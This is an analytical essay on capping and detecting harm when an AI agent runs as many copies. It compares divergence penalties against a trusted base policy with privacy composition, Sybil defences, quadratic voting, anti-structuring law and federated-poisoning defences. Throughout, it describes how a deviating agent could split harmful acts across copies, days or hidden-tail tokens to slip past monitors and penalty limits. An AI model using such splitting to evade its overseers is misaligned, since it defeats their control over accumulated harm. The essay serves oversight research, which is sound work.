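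The guarantee is also weaker in practice than in the proof. The program checks the divergence on samples, so it may miss situations where the policy changed a lot, and an update can overshoot the threshold before the program stops.

MA-FPPO's optional penalty for moving away from the initial policy is closer to a safety penalty. In the researchers' tests, removing it gave higher final returns in three of four settings. The tests measured only task performance, so the results don't show whether the penalty would have prevented harm.

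### The same argument with a trusted base policy

The one-at-a-time replacement also works when the comparison is with a trusted base policy, and it covers a case that caused trouble earlier, in which copies change each other's situations. Suppose each copy chooses independently given what it has seen. For every choice, take the total variation between what the copy does and what a base copy would do in the same situation. Add these up over all copies and choices, averaging over the situations that the agent's copies actually reach, and call the result V. Then

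the probability of any event changes by at most V,

compared with a group of base copies. To see why, replace the base copies' choices with the agent's, one at a time. Each replacement changes the event's probability by at most the total variation of that choice.

In the example of the two copies that shared a password file, copy A leaves the password there 2% of the time instead of 1%, which adds 0.01 to V. Copy B always deletes the database when it finds the password, whereas a base copy would do so half the time. That distance of 0.5 arises in only 2% of cases, so it adds another 0.01. V is therefore 0.02, while the chance of losing the database rises by 0.015, from 0.005 to 0.02.

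The bound also covers threshold harm, because it applies to every event, including "at least ten copies act". Like other limits on total variation, however, it does little to rule out rare disasters, and it counts harmless changes as well as harmful ones. It fails if the copies coordinate through shared random numbers that the comparison leaves out.

### Language models that run parallel subagents

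Recent language-model systems can split a task among many subagents, which are instances launched by a main agent called the orchestrator. The most detailed public account describes a system that trains only the orchestrator, so it does not need to divide a divergence limit among copies.

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on a model from Moonshot AI, describes Agent Swarm. According to Kimi's announcement, a swarm can have up to 100 subagents and take up to 1,500 coordinated steps. During training, the subagents run on fixed earlier versions of the model. Their outputs count as observations, like web search results, and the training objective excludes their records.

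Moonshot's team gives two reasons for freezing the subagents. A correct final answer doesn't show that every subagent did well, so it is hard to decide which ones to reward, and training everything together is unstable. Freezing them also removes the difficulty that Sun and colleagues analyzed. A frozen teammate adds nothing to the summed total variation, so the orchestrator can use the whole limit. (The team does switch from small subagents to larger ones partway through, which changes the orchestrator's surroundings all at once.)

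The orchestrator's own limit applies to each token. The objective penalizes the squared log-ratio between the new and previous policies at every token and averages these penalties over all tokens in the batch. Tokens whose log-ratio falls outside a fixed interval are excluded from the reward term. The stated objective has no term for individual subagents and no comparison with a fixed base policy.

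Like KL divergence, a squared penalty is smaller when a change is split into several smaller ones. Doubling one token's probability gives a penalty of (ln 2)² ≈ 0.48, before weighting. If ten tokens each become about 7% likelier, the whole sequence also becomes twice as likely, but the penalties add up to only 0.048. This hardly matters for stable training, but it would matter if a designer relied on the same term to keep an orchestrator close to a trusted policy.

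*Kimi K2.5* rewards the orchestrator for launching subagents because training may otherwise settle on using one agent for everything. That reward alone could lead the orchestrator to launch many subagents without dividing the work usefully, so *Kimi K2.5* adds a second reward for subtasks that subagents complete. Both rewards fade to zero during training. Accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose together.

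So if a designer later used such a model as the base policy, launching a hundred copies might be ordinary behavior for it and add little to the penalty.

The system also applies a version of the maximum rule to time instead of divergence. Training limits "critical steps", which count the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent in each parallel group. A hundred subagents that take 15 steps each in parallel count the same as one that takes 15 steps. This is right for waiting time, since the user waits only for the slowest subagent. As a limit on computation or harm, it would have the weakness described earlier, because the other 99 subagents add nothing to the count.

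The approach seems to have worked well for its purpose. On WideSearch, a test of broad information gathering, a swarm scored 79.0%, compared with 72.7% for one agent, and finished up to 4.5 times faster.

Other systems also keep most of their parts fixed. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey, describes AgentFlow, whose planner, tool executor, verifier and solution generator are mostly frozen copies of one 7-billion-parameter model. It also describes a system in which training changes only the planner that directs searches for a frozen generator. That planner's objective subtracts a penalty for excessive planning.

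Little is public about how companies other than Moonshot train such systems. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), also a survey, treats Kimi K2.5 as the only industrial system it covers that explicitly discloses training the orchestrator with reinforcement learning. The survey relies on product material for OpenAI's Codex, which runs coding agents in parallel, and does not claim that a multi-agent training objective for it is public. It cites up to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps for Moonshot's later K2.6, but only as a description of what the product can run.

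Freezing the subagents would make a safety penalty easier to calculate if the frozen version is the trusted base. Each subagent would then do what a base copy would do with the same instructions, so only the orchestrator could diverge. But this baseline assumes that base copies obey the messages they receive, so the designer would still have to limit how many subagents the orchestrator launches and what it may tell them to do.

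## How do other fields stop one large act from being split into many small ones?

Most fields add up the parts before applying a limit, so splitting an act gains nothing. This works only if someone knows which parts belong to the same actor. Voting systems, peer-to-peer networks and banks struggle to identify them, but an operator who launches copies of an agent may have a list of those copies.

Privacy research has the most developed way of adding up the parts, and it measures them with the maximum log-ratio.

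### Privacy losses add up

Differential privacy limits how much published statistics can reveal about any one person. Suppose a hospital publishes the number of its patients who have some disease, after adding random noise. Each patient has good protection if the published figure would have been almost as likely without that patient's record. Vadhan and Wang (2021), in *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy*, state this precisely. Let x and x′ be two datasets that differ by one record, and let M be the procedure that produces the published result. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set T of possible results,

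Pr[ M(x) ∈ T ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[ M(x′) ∈ T ].

So ε caps the maximum log-ratio between a result's probabilities with and without one person's record. With ε = 0.1, one person's record can make a result at most about 10.5% more likely. The cap applies in both directions because x and x′ can be swapped, whereas a quantilizer's cap limits only how much more likely the agent makes an outcome. Otherwise the mathematics is the same, with the agent in place of one dataset and the base policy in place of the other.

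Suppose the hospital publishes 100 such statistics, each with independent noise and ε = 0.1. The probability of the whole list is the product of the individual probabilities, so its log-ratio is the sum of 100 log-ratios, which is at most 10 nats. This result, called basic composition, is the sum rule applied to the maximum log-ratio.

The addition depends on independent noise. The hospital generates the noise and has no reason to corrupt it, but a deviating agent controls its own randomness. In COORDINATED, each copy's maximum log-ratio is zero, but the group's is 451 nats. For the theorem to apply to the agent, the designer has to cap each copy's log-ratio given everything the earlier copies did. The joint ratio is the product of these conditional ratios, so the caps add up as they do for the hospital.

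### Paying less than the full sum

A total of 10 nats is very pessimistic. In the worst case allowed by ε = 0.1, each statistic works like a coin that lands heads 52.5% of the time if a person's record is present and 47.5% if it is absent. Each toss raises or lowers the log-ratio by 0.1, and most of these changes cancel. With the record present, the total averages 0.5 nats with a standard deviation of 1. It reaches 10 only if all 100 coins land heads, which has a probability of about 10⁻²⁸.

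Advanced composition takes advantage of this by tolerating a small probability δ on top of the cap:

Pr[ M(x) ∈ T ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[ M(x′) ∈ T ] + δ.

In a common explicit form, the theorem gives k releases a combined cap of

ε · √(2k · ln(1/δ)) + k · ε · (e^ε − 1).

For 100 releases at ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this cap is 4.80 + 1.05 ≈ 5.9 nats instead of 10. Vadhan and Wang also quote an exact formula for the lowest cap that always holds, which gives about 4.3 nats here. When ε is small, the main term grows with √k instead of k.

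The same reasoning reduces the penalty for SPREAD, in which 99 copies each act with probability 0.02 instead of 0.01. Its maximum log-ratio is 68.6 nats, but the group reaches that value only if all 99 copies act. More than ten copies act only about once in 200,000 times, and with ten acts the log-ratio is 6.0 nats.

For rare disasters, though, δ can cancel the saving. Suppose the base policy causes a disaster with probability one in a trillion. A cap of 10 nats limits the agent's probability to about 1 in 45 million. A cap of 5.9 nats with δ = 10⁻⁵ allows 1 in 100,000, because δ is added to the limit no matter how rare the disaster is. A designer could choose a much smaller δ, such as Vadhan and Wang's example of 2⁻⁶⁰, but the formula above then gives 10.2 nats for the 100 releases, which is no better than adding them up.

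### When the maximum is enough

Suppose instead that 99 hospitals each publish a statistic about their own patients, and no patient attends more than one hospital. Removing one patient's record changes only one hospital's data, so the other 98 results are exactly as likely as before. Their log-ratios are zero, so the total is at most the largest ε of any hospital. Privacy researchers call this maximum rule parallel composition.

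*Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes similar bookkeeping in a proposed web standard that lets advertisers measure whether their ads lead to purchases. Each browser divides its user's history into periods, such as weeks, and gives each period its own budget. A measurement uses up budget only in periods that contain a relevant ad.

The maximum would also be the right penalty if 99 copies each served a different customer and the designer wanted to promise each customer that their own risk had grown by no more than a fixed factor. It depends only on the copy that diverges most, so it does not limit how many customers are harmed. That is acceptable in differential privacy, which guarantees each person's protection separately, but not for a designer concerned with harm that adds up across copies.

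### Queries that run at the same time

The composition theorems originally covered lists of finished results. In practice, an analyst may query several private databases at once and use an answer from one to choose the next query for another. The databases still generate independent noise, but the analyst's choices link their answers.

Vadhan and Wang argue that this needed its own theorem, partly because a similar assumption fails in cryptography. A zero-knowledge protocol lets someone prove a claim without revealing anything else, but a standard protocol can reveal more when one prover runs several proofs at once.

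Vadhan and Wang prove that when every database satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0, interleaving the questions causes no extra privacy loss. The losses add up as before, and the √k saving still applies. For the simple sum, they switch the databases from x to x′ one at a time, much like the replacement argument that bounded a team's change by its summed total variation. For the √k saving, they show that a procedure given only one biased coin toss can imitate any interactive database with a given ε. An analyst questioning 100 databases, in any order, therefore learns no more than someone who sees 100 coin tosses made in advance.

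Their result was much weaker when the databases themselves used a positive δ. For 100 databases at ε = 0.1, basic composition multiplies δ by 100, while their bound for interleaved questions multiplied it by about 209,000. *Composition Theorems for Interactive Differential Privacy* (2022) studied this gap and other versions of differential privacy, and *Concurrent Composition for Differentially Private Continual Mechanisms* (2024) studied systems that publish results continually.

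Copies of an agent also run at the same time and react to each other's output. The theorem suggests that this alone doesn't invalidate a sum of maximum log-ratios, provided each copy's cap holds no matter what that copy has read.

### Separate budgets and pooled answers

Many privacy systems give each analyst a separate budget, which is the same as capping each copy. *DProvDB* (2023) allows different analysts different amounts of privacy loss. It assumes that the law forbids them to share answers, but considers how to limit the damage if they share them anyway.

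When analysts pool their answers, the privacy losses add up. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (2026), which concerns language-model services that look things up in stored documents, proves that k colluding accounts with n queries each are equivalent to one analyst with kn queries. *Cookie Monster* (2024), which introduced the browser bookkeeping described above, finds that when advertisers collude, a user's privacy loss can reach twice the sum of the advertisers' budgets. The doubling comes from public information that advertisers use to choose their queries, and it disappears if no advertiser looks at its partners' public information.

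Tholoniat and colleagues show that separate budgets can fail even if nobody colludes. A news site might choose between a shoe ad and a hat ad based on bids, which may depend on what both sellers learned from earlier measurements. What the hat seller learned therefore affects the data that the shoe seller measures next. In the worst case, the privacy loss to a single seller grows in proportion to the number of sellers. This resembles the case of the two copies that shared a password file, where one copy changed the situation the other faced.

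One remedy is a single budget for everybody, but an attacker can use it up by registering many fake websites, and honest advertisers then can't measure anything. A fixed limit on the summed divergence of many copies would have the same weakness, since one misbehaving copy could use up the whole allowance. Tholoniat and colleagues add quotas for individual sites and limit how many quotas one user action can activate. An attacker's share then depends on how many real people click rather than how many websites the attacker registers. They report that the draft standard has adopted this method. A designer could similarly tie the copies' allowance to the number of jobs that people assign, which an agent can't increase by launching copies.

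The data holder can also choose the noise so that pooled answers reveal no more than the most accurate one. Suppose one analyst is allowed an answer with ε = 1 and another an answer with ε = 0.1. If the noise is independent, the pooled privacy loss can reach 1.1. If the system instead makes the second answer by adding more noise to the first, the second reveals nothing new and the pooled loss stays at 1. *Multi-tier Differential Private Query Release* (2026) requires that no group of analysts have a pooled loss above the largest budget in the group. *Private Lossless Multiple Release* (2025) notes that any private procedure can come within a constant factor of this limit.

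The maximum can be the right measure of privacy loss even when everyone queries the same data, as long as all the answers derive from one noisy result. Forked copies of an agent are similar, because a deviation in their shared history should count only once. But the data holder adds the shared noise deliberately to protect people, while nothing prevents a copy from deviating further after the split.

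### Fake identities

Many networks give the same task to several computers so that a single faulty or dishonest one can't do much damage. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), points out that this protection fails if one computer can pose as several. He calls the forging of identities a Sybil attack.

A network without a trusted authority can test newcomers by making each one perform a task that takes substantial resources, such as solving a computational puzzle. Douceur proves that an attacker with 50 times the resources of the weakest honest participant can still pass as 50 participants. Douceur also proves that if the network doesn't test everyone at the same moment, the attacker can reuse its resources to create any number of identities one after another.

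Letting accepted participants vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem. If a newcomer needs ten vouchers, ten cooperating attackers can admit as many fakes as they like. Even a single weak attacker can gain extra identities if honest participants run their tests at different times. With 1,000 honest participants and a requirement of ten vouchers, the attacker can pass the tests of 100 separate groups of ten, using a different name for each group, to obtain 100 identities.

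Douceur concludes that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible unless all participants have nearly equal resources and coordinate their tests across the whole network. He considers neither condition realistic in a large system.

In a Sybil attack, one actor creates many identities. This defeats any rule that gives each identity its own allowance, such as a cap on each copy. It also defeats an average, because adding identities that deviate little or not at all lowers the average. The sum is safer but still depends on a complete list of the copies that deviate.

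Douceur's result is strongest for networks with no central authority, so it applies less well to a company that runs an agent on its own servers. The company is a central authority. It starts every process, so it can count the copies and give each a credential that an outsider can't forge. It loses this advantage if the agent can rent computers elsewhere. Douceur also warns that a system may rely on an authority without anyone noticing. One storage network identified computers partly by their internet addresses, so it depended on whoever assigned them. A proposed internet privacy feature, unrelated to the storage network, would have removed much of the protection this gave against fake identities. An operator that counts copies by counting processes takes a similar risk, because a software change could let one process run several agents.

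### Ten votes for the price of ten

Quadratic voting is the closest parallel to summed KL divergence. Each voter receives credits, and casting v votes on an issue uses v² of them. The first vote uses 1 credit, the second 3 more and the third 5 more, so only people who care a great deal about an issue will cast many votes on it.

Ten votes cost one person 100 credits. If the same person controls ten identities and each buys one vote, the total is only 10 credits. In general, V votes spread over n identities cost V²/n. This is the discount that any convex penalty gives for splitting. Turned around, the formula shows how much influence a fixed number of credits K can buy:

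votes = √K · √n.

A voter with four times as many identities gets twice as many votes. Likewise, if total KL is fixed, the number of extra harmful acts an agent can commit across n copies grows as √n, as long as each copy's deviation is small.

If an election office knows that ten identities belong to one person, it can add up their votes and square the total, so that the person spends the full 100 credits. A designer can do the same with copies by adding up their deviations and then applying the convex penalty to the total. Ten copies that each add 0.01 to the chance of an act would then incur the same penalty as one copy that adds 0.1.

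This correction isn't always fair. Quadratic voting is meant to let ten people with separate interests buy one vote each, for 10 credits in total. Ten copies of an agent are more like one voter if they share a goal and closer to ten if they work for unrelated customers, although a flaw inherited from their shared model would still affect every customer at once.

### Rewards that favor neither splitting nor merging

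Cryptocurrencies have to solve this problem without knowing who anyone is. Bitcoin miners compete to solve a computational puzzle, and the first to succeed receives a reward. A miner's chance of winning is proportional to its computing power, so a miner with 10% of the total power wins 10% of the rewards on average, whether it uses one account or a thousand.

Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, ask which other rules would have this property. They consider every rule that turns a list of miners' computing power into a list of expected rewards, none of them negative, and require four things:

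- Symmetry: a miner's reward depends on its computing power and not on its name.
- Strong budget balance: the rewards add up to exactly the one unit available.
- Sybil-proofness: a miner can't gain by dividing its power among several accounts.
- Weak collusion-proofness: if several miners merge and share the reward in proportion to their power, at least one of them doesn't gain.

They prove that only the proportional rule meets all four requirements when miners care only about their average reward. The proof starts with m miners who have one unit of power each. Each receives 1/m, by symmetry and budget balance. Next, suppose one miner holds h of the m units and the others have one unit each. If the rule gave this miner less than h/m, it could split into h one-unit accounts and receive h/m in total. If the rule gave it more than h/m, then h one-unit miners could all gain by merging. The miner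 must therefore receive exactly h/m. Repeating this step for each additional large miner covers every other case.

Two alternative rules show what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose a miner with two units of power faces a rival that also has two:

| Reward in proportion to | One account | Two accounts with one unit each | The rule favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 50% | 50% | Neither |
| The square of computing power | 50% | 33% | Merging |
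| The square root of computing power | 50% | 59% | Splitting |

The square-root rule works like quadratic voting, in which a voter's number of votes is the square root of the credits they spend. Summed total variation, which splitting leaves unchanged, corresponds to the proportional rule.

The theorem applies less directly to penalties, because a blockchain has a fixed reward to divide, whereas a designer can choose any total penalty. Any penalty that depends only on the sum of the deviations, such as the squared total from the voting example, is therefore neutral between splitting and merging. Chen and colleagues find similar freedom when a rule may withhold part of the reward. The rule can then multiply everyone's proportional share by a factor that depends on the total computing power, as long as that factor never falls when the total rises.

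A harder problem is that an agent's deviations, unlike computing power, don't come in interchangeable units. A blockchain can estimate a miner's power by counting the miner's solutions to easier puzzles, but no comparable count exists for deviations.

The proportional rule also stops being neutral once miners care about risk. A small miner might wait years for a reward, so it joins a pool that pays small amounts regularly. Chen and colleagues prove that if miners are risk-averse and each reward goes to a single winner, no rule that pays anything can be symmetric, be affordable, and discourage both splitting and merging. A rule can meet all these conditions if the system divides every reward among the miners instead of drawing a winner.

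An agent may also care about more than averages. If it needs only one success, it would choose CONCENTRATED over SPREAD, even under a penalty that is neutral on average.

### Discounting participants that act alike

Federated learning trains a shared model on many people's devices without collecting their data. Each device computes a change to the model from its own data, and a central server averages the changes. An attacker with many fake devices can dominate this average.

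*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) demonstrates the attack on a model that recognizes handwritten digits. Ten honest participants each held examples of one digit. The attackers held images of 1s labeled as 7s.

| Attackers | 1s that the model read as 7s | Accuracy on the digit 1 | Accuracy on the other digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 96.5% | 90.2% |
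| 1 | 35.9% | 60.7% | 89.4% |
| 2 | 96.2% | 0% | 88.8% |

Two attackers were enough because only one honest participant held any 1s. Accuracy on the other digits hardly changed, so someone who checked only overall performance might not have noticed much.

The FoolsGold defense relies on the fact that fake participants with a common goal push the model in similar directions. The server adds up each participant's past changes and measures the angle between every pair of these totals. A participant whose total closely matches another's loses most or all of its influence, while one whose changes are unusual keeps its full weight. The method doesn't require knowing how many attackers there are.

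With five attackers and ten honest participants, FoolsGold kept the attack's success rate below 1% on both the digits and a set of face images. This held even when every honest participant had a uniform sample of all the data, which made their changes more alike. FoolsGold also stopped the attack with 990 attackers and ten honest participants. Multi-Krum, an older defense that discards the changes furthest from the rest, works only when at most a third of the participants are attackers.

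FoolsGold did worst against a single attacker, who has no accomplice to resemble. Attackers who know about it can also disguise themselves in pairs. One adds random noise to its change and the other subtracts the same noise, so the two changes look different but have the same combined effect. This worked when the server compared all the model's parameters, but failed when it compared only the most influential tenth or fewer. In another attack, fake participants sent harmful changes only while their past changes looked sufficiently different. This attack could still succeed at the strictest setting tested, but it needed at least ten fakes for each honest participant who held examples of the targeted digit.

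*Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) later confirmed that FoolsGold resists Sybils much better than plain averaging, but noted that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of participants. 10,000 copies would require about 50 million comparisons.

Undefended federated learning uses the average rule. The FoolsGold defense is closer to joint measurement, because it responds to similarities between participants that no individual record would show. However, it compares participants only in pairs, so it could miss coordination that appears only in the group as a whole.

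The parallel fails because FoolsGold relies on honest participants differing from one another. Honest copies of one model resemble each other by design, and with the same prompt they may write nearly the same answer, so a similarity test would flag them as Sybils. Fung and colleagues found a milder version of this error: when FoolsGold compared very few parameters, honest participants appeared to be colluding. A designer could instead compare how the copies depart from the base policy, which removes the resemblance they inherited from it. But if training has given every copy the same useful improvement, their departures will match too.

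### Cash deposits by the same person

Banks in the United States must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Two deposits of $6,000 would each fall below this limit, so regulators require banks to add them up. Under eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, several cash transactions count as one if the bank knows they were made by or for the same person and the cash paid in, or the cash paid out, totals more than $10,000 in one business day. Transactions at all the bank's domestic branches are counted together.

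FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012), guidance from the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, gives the example of someone who deposits $5,000 in a personal account and, later that day, $6,000 in an employer's account. If the bank knows that the same person made both deposits, it must report a total of $11,000.

The rule is harder to apply when the depositors are companies. FinCEN presumes that separately incorporated businesses are separate persons, even if they have the same owner. A bank can set this presumption aside if the businesses share staff and an address, or if one repeatedly pays the other's bills. Deposits of $6,000 by one such company and $5,000 by the other then count as a single deposit of $11,000.

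US banks must report a customer's cash deposits if they total more than $10,000 in one day. This is the sum rule with a threshold on the total. Someone who deposits $9,000 on each of five days never exceeds the daily threshold, so a separate offense called structuring covers transactions of any size, on any number of days and at any number of banks, if their purpose is to avoid the report. A divergence allowance that reset each day would also let an agent spread a large act over several days, and a designer would find it much harder to prove the agent's purpose than a prosecutor would to prove a depositor's.

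Regulators can also lower the reporting threshold so that splitting takes more work. National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026) describes an order that, until March 2027, requires some businesses near the Mexican border to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. Someone with $100,000 could avoid a report under the usual threshold by making ten transactions of $10,000, but would need more than a hundred transactions under this one. Software may be able to take a hundred small steps almost as easily as ten. A low threshold also produces more reports about ordinary customers. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that the Treasury may raise the longstanding thresholds and take into account how long a bank has known a customer.

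Unlike a bank, an operator doesn't have to guess whether two of its copies belong to the same agent, and it can see both even if neither can see the other. FinCEN has considered a similar situation, in which a customer wired money through two agents of one company, and the company knew about both transactions though neither agent knew about the other's. The operator's disadvantage is that a copy's divergence depends on the measure and the base policy, while dollars add up exactly and every teller counts them the same way.

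When different companies run copies of one model, it is again unclear which copies should count as the same person. FinCEN's criteria suggest deciding by how the copies operate instead of who made them, so copies would count together if they shared memory, instructions or money, but not if they shared only their weights. That seems reasonable for deliberate coordination, but it would miss a defect in the weights that makes every copy deviate slightly in the same direction without contact.

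## Can many small deviations be detected and measured?

An operator can only estimate how far its copies diverge from the base policy. The estimate can be quite good if the operator can calculate how likely each policy was to produce a given output. If the operator can only watch what the copies do, it may need thousands of observations to notice a deviation like SPREAD.

### When both probabilities can be calculated

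When a language model's weights are available, the operator can score each copy's text under both the agent's model and the base model. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* describes the usual method, which is to subtract the base model's log-probability from the agent's for each token the copy wrote, then add up the differences. The sum is the log-ratio for that text. Its average over many texts is the KL divergence, so it is an unbiased estimate, but a very noisy one when the divergence is small.

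*Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) compares this estimator with two others. Let r be the base policy's probability for the sampled output divided by the agent's. The table shows all three estimators applied to one copy in SPREAD, whose true divergence is 0.0039 nats.

| Estimator | If the copy acts | If it refrains | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −ln r (the log-ratio) | 0.693 | −0.0102 | 0.0039 | 0.098 |
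| (ln r)²/2 | 0.240 | 0.00005 | 0.0049 | 0.034 |
| r − 1 − ln r | 0.193 | 0.00005 | 0.0039 | 0.027 |

The log-ratio's standard deviation is 25 times the quantity it estimates. The second estimator is less noisy but biased. The third adds r − 1 to the log-ratio, which cancels much of the noise. This leaves the average unchanged because r averages to 1 under the agent's policy.

The third estimator can fail badly when the agent has nearly stopped doing something that the base policy often does, because r is then enormous on the rare occasions when the agent does it. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, fine-tuned a small model to write positive film reviews and measured its divergence from the original. The log-ratio gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16. The third estimator gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of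 2.54, mostly because of occasional negative reviews. Their method computes the exact divergence over all possible next tokens at each position, instead of using only the token that the copy wrote. It gave 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.11, and they prove that its variance never exceeds the log-ratio's.

Storing a probability for every possible token takes a lot of memory, so some methods keep only the most likely few and merge the rest, the tail, into one category. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) shows that the merged estimate is too low by exactly the divergence inside the tail. Rare harmful acts are likely to be in that tail. Suppose the base policy gives the tail 2% in total, including 0.01% for a harmful command, and the agent raises the command to 1% while keeping the tail at 2%. The true divergence is 0.039 nats, but the merged estimate is zero. *EMA Policy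 Gradient* corrects this by also sampling one token from the tail, which makes the estimate right on average but noisier.

Zhang also warns that replacing negative estimates with zero causes bias. In SPREAD, 98% of copies refrain and have a log-ratio of −0.0102. If the operator replaces these negative values with zero, the average rises to 0.0139 nats, 3.5 times the true value.

### Measuring a divergence and penalizing it

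*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of using divergence estimates in training and found that an estimator can measure the divergence correctly and still be useless as a penalty. A developer can subtract the estimate from the reward or add it to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes directly. When the estimate is added to the loss, the software calculates how a change in the model alters the estimate on texts already sampled, but not how the change alters which texts the model will write. For the plain log-ratio, the calculated effect averages to zero because the probabilities of all texts must still sum to one, so the penalty pushes the model in no particular direction.

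Shah and colleagues trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics questions. Subtracting the log-ratio from the reward gave the correct gradient and stable training. Adding it to the loss made training unstable at several penalty weights. Training was stable with the third estimator in the loss, although its gradient is biased. Training collapsed when they put that estimator in the reward. The configurations with unbiased gradients produced better models, both on mathematics and on science questions outside the training data.

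*EMA Policy Gradient* recommends a different penalty for long reasoning tasks. Each token is penalized only for its own divergence, whereas the correct gradient for a whole text penalizes each token for all the divergence that follows it. The recommended penalty may well train better reasoners. For a safety penalty, including the later divergence seems preferable, because an early choice can lead a copy into situations where it deviates.

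### Errors that add up across copies

If n copies act independently and each deviates by a fixed amount, the total divergence grows with n, but the error in its estimate grows only with √n because the copies' random errors partly cancel. If an agent instead splits a fixed deviation over more copies, the total shrinks. For small deviations, the variance of the log-ratio is about twice the KL divergence, so the estimate of a summed divergence of K nats has a standard error of about √(2K), which is √(2/K) times the true value.

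For SPREAD, the total is 0.39 nats, and the exact standard error from one round of observation, in which every copy has one opportunity to act, is 0.98 nats. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the total takes about 640 rounds, or about 50 with the third estimator. If the agent spreads the same deviation over 9,900 copies, the standard error from one round is 20 times the total.

Systematic errors are worse because they don't cancel. Developers usually generate text with one program, the inference engine, and train the model with another. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) lists reasons why the two programs give different results even with identical weights, including lower-precision storage during generation and differences in summation order. The order can change a sum because computers round after each operation.

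Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?*, measured a gap of 0.0008 nats per token between an ordinary inference engine and the training program. Over five tokens, this gap adds up to the divergence of one copy in SPREAD. Over 16,384 tokens, the longest response they allowed, it adds up to about 13 nats, nearly three times the penalty for CONCENTRATED. An operator who took the agent's probabilities from the inference engine and the base policy's from the training program would penalize every unmodified copy for this gap, and the total penalty would grow in proportion to the number of copies.

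Training can tolerate far more mismatch than this kind of measurement can. Yu and colleagues studied distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher's scores on the model's own responses. One 7-billion-parameter model learned equally well when the mismatch was more than 200 times its ordinary size. With that much mismatch, a 1,000-token answer would appear to diverge by about 160 nats.

The simplest remedy is to score both policies with the same program and number format. An unmodified copy then has a log-ratio of exactly zero, provided the program gives repeatable results. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead reduce the gap at its source by replacing the common 16-bit format BF16 with FP16, which distinguishes values eight times more finely. If copies run on a less precise engine, their behavior changes, and scoring both policies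 on the standard engine would miss part of that change. Yu and colleagues measure it separately by generating some responses with the less precise engine and scoring the same tokens on both engines. They checked six configurations in 24 minutes on one graphics processor.

### Temperature, tools and long records

The operator has to use the probabilities from which the copies actually sampled. Language-model software can raise the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely choices more common. Suppose a copy chooses between the harmful act at 1% and refraining at 99%. Doubling the temperature replaces each probability with its square root and rescales, so the act becomes

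√0.01 / (√0.01 + √0.99) ≈ 9.1%.

The copy is now nine times as likely to do harm, a divergence of 0.12 nats, although its weights haven't changed. An operator who compares the two models' unadjusted probabilities would measure zero divergence. Zhang therefore requires the logged probabilities to include temperature and any other sampling adjustments. According to PyTorch's documentation page for the third estimator, *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the result estimates neither direction of KL divergence if the tokens came from some other distribution.

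Tool outputs, such as search results, should be included in the context but left out of the sum. A tool responds to a given request in the same way whether the agent or the base policy sent it, so its output adds zero to the true log-ratio. If the operator scored that output as though the copy had written it, any difference between the two models' predictions of the text would add error. Messages from other copies should also stay in the context and out of the sum, because the sender's penalty already covers them.

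Long records also make it harder to reuse old data. *A Comedy of Estimators* notes that if an older version of the model wrote the texts, correcting for this requires multiplying probability ratios over the whole text, and their product varies greatly when the text is long. Correcting each token separately is more stable but incomplete. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this adjusts the chance of the next token given the text so far, but not the chance of reaching that text. Scoring copies on a fixed set of saved conversations has the same limitation, because it shows how they would continue those conversations but not how often they would get into them.

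### When only behavior is visible

An operator that can't calculate the agent's probabilities has to judge from the copies' actions whether they still follow the base policy. For a specific hypothesis about the deviation, the likelihood-ratio test adds up the log-ratios of everything observed and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold t. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same false-alarm rate misses fewer deviations of that kind.

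Every list of acts that triggers the alarm is at least eᵗ times as likely under the deviation as under the base policy. Summing over these lists shows that base copies cause a false alarm with probability at most e⁻ᵗ. If n independent copies each diverge by K nats, their total log-ratio is close to nK when n is large. The operator can therefore set t slightly below nK and catch nearly every deviating group, with a false-alarm probability of about e⁻ⁿᴷ. By Stein's lemma, no test can make the false-alarm probability fall at a faster exponential rate while keeping the probability of a miss below a fixed level.

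So the summed KL divergence is also the expected evidence against the group. Each copy in SPREAD contributes 0.0039 nats per opportunity, so reaching 5 nats takes about 1,300 copies watched for one round, or 99 copies watched for 13 rounds. Among 1,300 copies, the base policy produces an average of 13 harmful acts and SPREAD produces 26. An alarm set at 20 acts goes off falsely about 4% of the time and misses SPREAD about 10% of the time. Reducing these rates to one false alarm in 1,000 and one miss in 20 takes a little over 3,000 copies. No single copy looks unusual, since a base copy also acts harmfully in one of every hundred opportunities on average.

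Summed KL's lower penalty for splitting therefore reflects a real difficulty in detection. By the time SPREAD has produced 5 nats of evidence, it has caused about 13 extra harmful acts. If the agent spreads the same number of extra acts per round over 9,900 copies, reaching 5 nats takes 1,000 rounds and about 990 extra acts.

These calculations assume that the operator knows the base rate exactly. With 9,900 copies, each copy's rate rises by only 0.01 percentage points, and estimating the base rate with a standard error that small takes about 990,000 observations of base copies.

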